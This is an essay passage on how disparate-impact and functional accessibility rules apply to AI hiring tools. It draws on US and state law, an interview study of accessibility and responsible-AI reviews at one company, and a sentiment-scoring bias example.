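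In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Since then the EEOC has closed investigations that relied on disparate impact alone, the Justice Department has called the EEOC's reading of it unconstitutional, and the Labor Department has stopped requiring contractors to collect disability data.

The functional rules remain in Section 508, which still governs what federal agencies buy, and in the ADA, which still forbids employers to use unjustified tests that screen out even one disabled person. Federal officials therefore still have rules against interviews without captions, but they now seldom pursue employers over unequal pass rates alone. Applicants can still sue over those rates because Congress has not changed the statute that allows such suits.

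States have kept more of the group approach. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated decisions and treat an employer's testing for bias as relevant evidence. They also state that a tool measuring something like reaction time may disadvantage disabled applicants, who may need an accommodation.

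| Rule | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Section 508 | Functional requirements |
| ADA | Effects on one disabled person or a class of disabled people |
| Title VII, on race and sex | Group results, now mainly through private claims |
| Illinois | Discriminatory effects on protected groups |
| California | Discriminatory effects and individual accommodation |
| New York City | Published impact ratios, with no minimum |
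| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Notice to applicants, which is neither form |

### Two reviews inside one company

Rules that use both forms still depend on someone inside a company to apply them. In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 engineers, designers, safety analysts and others who worked on generative AI at one large technology company, where the researchers also worked.

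The company had two sets of rules for launching a product. Its accessibility guidelines were long established and detailed, but they were written for ordinary screens and apps, and each team usually checked its own product. Its "responsible AI" guidelines, which covered matters such as safety and stereotypes, were newer, broader and often changing, and a central team handled most reviews. A missing caption was clearly an accessibility problem, but staff were less sure who should handle an image generator that drew a disabled person with an extra hand, and the company had no general way to decide.

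Both forms of requirement tended to omit disability. One safety analyst said that testers looked at gender, race and religion but "never focused on disability". Another had asked a team whether it had checked a system that detects people in images on users with bodily differences, as it had for skin tone, gender and age, and the question seemed to confuse the team. A third admitted that reviewers had not told teams to make certain launches work with a screen reader. One data scientist had dropped unintelligible recordings from an analysis after a colleague said they probably came from people with speech disabilities. Any accuracy figure based on the remaining recordings would have overstated the system's accuracy.

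The two sets of rules conflicted in one case, when a team wanted to launch a feature that would let blind users ask questions about images. A safety filter blocked descriptions of pornography and other content the company considered inappropriate, although sighted users could see the same images. The safety analyst who described the case thought the company should depart from its policy because blind users were getting less than everyone else. This is one person's account of a planned feature, so it does not show how many people the filter affected.

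A parity test of the filter would probably have missed the problem, because the filter could block the same share of descriptions for blind and sighted users even though only blind users depend on them. The problem is clear under a functional requirement that users who cannot see must be able to learn what a displayed image shows. The company may still have good reasons not to generate explicit text, so someone with authority over both policies has to decide what to do, perhaps by allowing plain descriptions of images that the product already displays.

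Filters can also fail disabled people in the opposite way. The European Disability Forum describes a 2021 study of software that scores how negative a sentence is. "My neighbour is a blind person" scored −0.50, while the same sentence with "mentally handicapped" scored −0.10. A hate-speech filter that removed everything below −0.30 would delete the harmless sentence and keep the one with the offensive term. Comparing the sentences reveals this fault, which a screen-reader test would not detect.

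### Duties that need an owner

Staff at the company often knew about a problem but could not get anyone to fix it. One manager compared an accessibility fault to a "hot potato" that the software and hardware teams passed between them. A data scientist said a single product involved the team that built it, the team that made the underlying model and the customer. Moharana and colleagues also found people taking responsibility themselves. The same manager spent six months pressing colleagues about accessibility on a new product before the company created a role for it.

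The interviews were at one company, usually with one person per team. They show that two separate reviews can leave a gap, but not that a combined review would close it. Canada's standard is only a year old and the EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply, so there is little experience with either.

The two texts differ in how clearly they assign responsibility. Accessibility Standards Canada requires a traceable chain of human responsibility and the names and contact details of those accountable for each system. But most of its clauses apply to "organizations", so an employer and its supplier could each expect the other to run the comparison of disabled and other users. The AI Act is clearer because it makes the supplier responsible for both forms of requirement, but Article 10 does not cover the employer's pass rates.

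For the interview tool, the supplier can add typed answers, the employer can caption the questions it records, and a third company may be the only one able to retrain the speech recogniser. A contract can assign each of these duties to the company best placed to carry it out. The duty to ensure comparable performance is the most likely to go unassigned, because it requires labels, money for testing and a threshold that no one has set. The right to another decision process is more likely to be honoured, since every applicant who needs it has a reason to ask for it and will know if the employer refuses. Combining the forms therefore closes gaps, but mostly through duties that an affected person can invoke or that one named party can carry out alone.
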